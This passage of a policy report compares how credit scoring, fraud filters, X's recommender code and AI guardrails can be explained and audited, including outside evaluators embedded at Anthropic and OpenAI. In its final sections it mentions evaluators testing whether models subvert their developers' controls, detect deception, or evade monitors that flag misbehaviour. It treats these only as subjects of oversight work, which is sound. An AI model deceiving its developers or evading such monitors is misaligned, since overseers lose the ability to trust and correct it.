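|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau | How it used the customer's data to calculate the score, if the score counts as a decision | A free copy of the credit report, if the customer asks within 60 days |
| Fraud company | Probably the same as the credit bureau, though it may claim trade secrecy | The same as the credit bureau, if it legally counts as a consumer reporting agency |
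| Bank | How it reached its own automated decision | The specific principal reasons, plus the credit score, its key factors and the credit bureau's contact details |

In the EU, the credit bureau could argue that its score didn't determine this refusal, since the customer would have failed the other checks anyway. The customer could reply that the bank refuses everyone who scores below 620. The SCHUFA judgment supports the customer, because the judges relied on what banks usually do when a score is too low. But they didn't consider an applicant who had also failed other checks. They ruled only on credit scores, so applying the judgment to a fraud filter is an inference, although the same reasoning fits that case.

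A counterfactual from the credit bureau wouldn't fill the gap either, because it would cover only the score, and the two judgments don't require the companies to work out a joint answer.

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that has used a credit report must include in its notice to the customer a statement that the reporting agency didn't make the decision and can't give the specific reasons for it, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Top Federal Reserve Compliance Violations in 2022*. The customer therefore has to rely on the lender, which bought the score and may know only the main factors behind it. Passing on those factors isn't enough, because the CFPB's commentary treats the factors that lowered a credit score and the reasons for refusing a loan as separate disclosures.

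The fraud filter creates the largest gap. The commentary doesn't mention fraud filters, but under its general rules the bank would need to give an accurate and specific reason, and "high risk" is hardly specific. To write a proper notice, the bank would have to get the detail about the phone number from the fraud company, so its contract with that company should guarantee access to such details.

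### When a short list of reasons helps

A list of four reasons can be accurate and still leave out whole stages. Suppose the bank picks the four factors that most lowered the credit score: late payments, card debts, a short credit history and several recent applications. The customer could spend a year improving all four, and the bank would still refuse them because of the phone number. The list probably wouldn't comply with US rules, since the reasons should come from the checks the customer failed, and they failed all three.

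A better method is to give one reason from each failed check before adding a second from any of them. The bank could list card debts, the phone number, and repayments that are too high for the customer's income. The proof about denials with several reasons shows that advice can work only if it covers every independent reason. Three items might be enough here, and paying off the credit card might deal with two of them by raising the score and reducing the monthly repayments.

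Four items won't always be enough. As the example with three scoring factors shows, a single score may require several improvements, and each further check adds at least one more. The CFPB's figure of four is only advice, so a lender could list five reasons or state that the list is incomplete. Still, the advice has a basis, since people may overlook the most important item in a long list.

Early exit can also shorten the list of reasons. If the bank stops after the credit score, then under the commentary the reasons come only from that score. The notice would be accurate and lawful, but the customer would discover the other problems only by trying again, as with the bank's assistant.

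Under another part of the commentary, when several lenders refuse an applicant and send a joint notice that includes their reasons, the notice must clearly show which reasons belong to which lender. This rule doesn't cover the suppliers behind a single lender, but the same format would help the bank's customer see that the credit bureau holds the information about card debts, the fraud company holds the phone record, and only the bank can change the income rule.

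### What carries over to guardrails

The gap in the SCHUFA case can also arise with guardrails. Suppose an online marketplace buys a classifier from a supplier and automatically closes any seller's account that scores above a threshold. The marketplace knows the score and the threshold, while the supplier knows how its classifier works. The *Digital Services Act* would require the marketplace, but not the supplier, to give the seller a statement of reasons. The SCHUFA reasoning might make the supplier responsible too, since losing an account can destroy someone's income. The supplier could reply that it scored the seller's listings, not the seller.

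Article 22 probably wouldn't apply to the student whose biology question a chatbot blocked, because one unanswered question is unlikely to affect anyone as seriously as a refused loan.

The US methods for choosing reasons are harder to apply to guardrail pipelines. They compare an applicant with others on one named factor at a time, and a classifier that reads a whole text has no such factors. The rule that reasons must come from the stage the person failed would be easy to apply, because a pipeline's log can record which stage blocked a request.

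Lenders can usually explain their rules without helping anyone evade them, because an applicant who pays off debts becomes a safer borrower. Fraud filters are closer to guardrails in this respect. An honest customer who is told about the phone number can correct a mistake, but a fraudster will just use a different number. In such cases, a company could follow the Court's approach to trade secrets by giving the full reason to an authority that can check it and letting the customer request that check.

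## What outside auditors can trace at X and at AI companies

An outside authority can check a company's reasons for a decision only if it can trace the decision back to its sources, which depends on what the company discloses. The social network X has published much of the code that determines what its users see. Anthropic and OpenAI have instead started letting a few evaluators work inside their companies under agreed conditions.

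### What X published

X released the code of its recommender, which assembles each user's "For You" timeline, in March 2023 and updated it heavily in September 2025. Its owner, Elon Musk, said in 2023 that the code would let outsiders work out "with reasonable accuracy" what users would probably see. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) examines how much an auditor can establish from the 2025 version. A review of 176 earlier algorithm audits had found only one that inspected source code directly.

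The recommender gathers about 1,700 posts, scores them with a model, and mixes the ranked posts with advertisements. Filters before and after scoring remove some posts, such as those more than 48 hours old. Four of the filters resemble guardrails, because they remove posts that X's language model, Grok, has labelled as spam, violence, gore or adult content. But most of the system ranks posts instead of blocking them. If nobody sees a post, its author usually can't tell whether a filter removed it or other posts outranked it.

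### Tracing backwards from the timeline

The release has about 615,000 lines of code, too many to read from start to finish, so Bekavac and Mayer worked backwards. They listed the components that X describes as active or new, found where the code that assembles the timeline uses each one, and set aside any code that the timeline never reaches. For the rest, they traced each piece of information to whatever produces it. They recorded a dead end, meaning a break in decision provenance, wherever the release lacked something that the running code needs.

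They also sorted the components into four classes.

| Class | What an auditor can see | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I, fully inspectable | The logic and its settings | The 48-hour limit |
| II, parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the values X uses | The penalty for posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, which is 0.75 in the code but which X can change |
| III, interface only | That the code requests something, and what kind of answer it gets | The step that attaches Grok's labels |
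| IV, opaque | Only a name | The table of "evergreen" posts, which X selects for extra distribution |

### Following a spam label

Suppose X removes someone's reply as spam. After scoring, a filter called GrokSpamFilter removes posts that have Grok's spam label. Working backwards, an auditor finds an earlier step that attached Grok's annotations to the reply, copying them from a cache of annotations Grok had already produced. The auditor can't trace the label any further because X didn't release the program that fills the cache, the instructions Grok received or Grok itself. Nothing in the release defines spam, either.

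The auditor can't be sure that the filter was running. Separate switches control the annotations and the filter. Both are off by default in the published code, but X can turn them on at run time. The auditor could tell the reply's author only that Grok may have labelled the reply as spam, so the author wouldn't know what to change.

### Thirteen dead ends

Bekavac and Mayer found three dead ends in Class II, six in Class III and four in Class IV. The table groups these 13 dead ends by what they mainly affect.

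| Mainly affects | Number | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| Safety filtering | 2 | How Grok produces its annotations; the definitions of its labels |
| Ranking | 5 | The two ranking models, Navi and Phoenix; interest-similarity scores; accounts' reputation scores; the 30 ranking weights |
| Extra distribution | 3 | The evergreen table; the index of evergreen videos; the system behind the video carousel |
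| Account badges | 1 | How accounts get the Gold, Gray and Legacy badges |
| Measurement | 1 | Which topic each of Grok's category numbers stands for |
| Several parts | 1 | The switches that turn components on and off |

The ranking model also uses Grok's annotations. The inventory omits some gaps in safety filtering. For example, X published the names of older safety labels such as "DoNotAmplify" but not what triggers them, and these labels aren't among the 13.

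Bekavac and Mayer conclude that the components that decide filtering and ranking fall into the two least inspectable classes. This is true of the models, but not of the 48-hour limit, which is fully visible, or the ranking weights, which are in Class II.

Navi predicts the probability of 15 kinds of engagement, such as a like or a reply. The code multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results. All 30 weights in the release are set to zero, so every post would get the same score. In the made-up example below, the order of two posts depends on how much a reply counts, so an auditor without the missing weights couldn't tell which post ranks higher. The last column uses a ratio from X's 2023 documentation, in which a reply counted 27 times as much as a like.

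| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score if both count equally | Score if a reply counts 27 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 1% | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| B | 5% | 3% | 0.08 | 0.86 |

Some decisions have become harder to trace since 2023. The 2023 code multiplied the scores of authors with the paid Blue checkmark by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. Anyone reading the code could see the size of that advantage. The 2025 code drops these multipliers and instead passes the author's verification status to Navi, which might raise or lower the score by any amount.

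The release also contains old code that can mislead an auditor. Bekavac and Mayer found references to 36 settings that looked like dead ends but belonged to 2023 code that the new timeline never reaches. Some of these settings control filters against posts from "competitor" accounts. An auditor who didn't check which code the timeline reaches might have accused X of currently hiding its competitors' posts.

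### What would remove the dead ends

The dead ends have four main causes, which call for different disclosures.

| Cause | Examples | Useful disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| X didn't release the code | The video carousel, the process that selects evergreen posts | The code, or the selection criteria and a sample of selected posts |
| X withheld a model or its training data | Navi, Phoenix, Grok | Grok's instructions, training objectives and accuracy for each label; test scores from the ranking models |
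| X changes settings at run time | The ranking weights, the switches | The values in use for each group of users in X's experiments |
| The code relies on a service outside the release | Interest-similarity scores | The service's code, or a record of what it received and returned |

The services in the last row include X's own systems, such as its user database, so X may hold some of the missing information itself. Some dead ends have more than one cause. Navi, for instance, is both a withheld model and an outside service, so publishing the ranking weights would show which kinds of engagement X rewards but not how Navi predicts them.

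An auditor could still learn something about Navi without getting the model. Bekavac and Mayer suggest asking X to score matched posts with the author's verification status switched on and off, which would measure how much the checkmark affects the score.

The paper is less consistent about Grok. In one passage, releasing Grok's instructions, training objectives and accuracy figures would move it from Class III to Class II, even if the model's learned weights stayed private. In another, the list of what to release also includes those weights. A company would probably be much more willing to release a set of instructions than a whole model.

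X has reasons to withhold some of this, since its ranking methods are trade secrets and people could use detailed moderation rules to evade the filters. Bekavac and Mayer accept that these concerns explain many of the gaps, but point out that outsiders can't tell from the release whether a particular omission is justified. They suggest that researchers use the 13 dead ends as a list of questions when requesting non-public data under the *Digital Services Act*. The act's data-access provisions neither mention nor exclude source code.

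### What code can't show about a past decision

Even a complete release would show what the system can do, but not what it did to a particular reply. Outsiders also can't confirm that the published code is the code X runs. In 2023 Musk said X would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours, but the public code has had only two substantial updates since its first release. X published a rewritten recommender separately in January 2026. Bekavac and Mayer didn't analyse it, so their findings may not describe the current timeline.

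To find out what happened to the reply, an auditor would need a record of the code version, the settings for that viewer, Grok's labels and the ranking model's scores. Running Grok again could produce a different label, so the stored label would be better evidence. X's code can also vary the ranking weights at random for each user and day, so the auditor would need to know whether that feature was on and what values it produced.

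### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

X lets anyone read part of its code. Anthropic and OpenAI give a few organisations much closer access, and the public has to rely on what those organisations report.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive "employee-like access". The team has six members and uses Anthropic's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) explains in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto the team's reports but can require redactions.

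In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the other two projects.

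| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Risk, including how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research | Whether models subvert their developers' controls, and whether OpenAI would detect it | How well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and similar behaviour |
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
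| Redaction | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request removal of intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Publication | METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether its findings depended on it | Two reports, which can explain how redactions affected the conclusions | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

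Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI refused. It will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so someone outside management can read the parts withheld from the public.

### Reasons for the restrictions, and objections

Anthropic says that some information about its safety work could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, so it wants evaluators to examine that information and publish their conclusions. But in the first results under this approach, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence its evaluators found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster.

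Despite the redactions, METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had let METR's evaluators read a private version of the report. They agreed that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Readers can't examine all the evidence behind that disagreement.

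A UK House of Commons committee then asked Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White (2026), who heads Anthropic in the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December and declined to supply the missing information even to the committee. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

The main objection to OpenAI's programme is that it offers less than the company promised. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to that. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that OpenAI hasn't met Altman's commitment. Apollo Research accepted its limited pilot weeks after arguing, in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external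 testing* (2026), that meaningful testing requires the same access that employees have.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. They also can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently, but they can report that OpenAI refused to confirm it.

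These limits would matter in an audit of guardrails, because the reasons for choosing a threshold may exist only in employees' messages or memories.

OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It also said evaluators can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's September principles for outside assessors included time to fix problems before publication. A delay makes sense if a report describes how to bypass a guardrail, but users would meanwhile be relying on a guardrail that OpenAI knows is faulty.

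### Whether evaluators can see guardrail logs

The access OpenAI describes includes its monitoring systems. METR will receive records of misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors flagged during one training run, and Transluce will read transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs. These records cover how models behaved in training, testing or internal use. They could show that a monitor missed a model's attempt to deceive its developers, but not why a guardrail blocked a customer's question.

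METR's broader access at Anthropic might extend to guardrail logs, but its November assessment dealt with the speed of AI research. An evaluator with the logs could look up the scores and versions behind a refusal, which nobody can do from X's published code. For business customers' traffic, they would usually have to do this within Anthropic's 30-day retention period. These projects assess models and safeguards in general, so a biology student who thinks a chatbot wrongly blocked their question would still have to take it up with the company.
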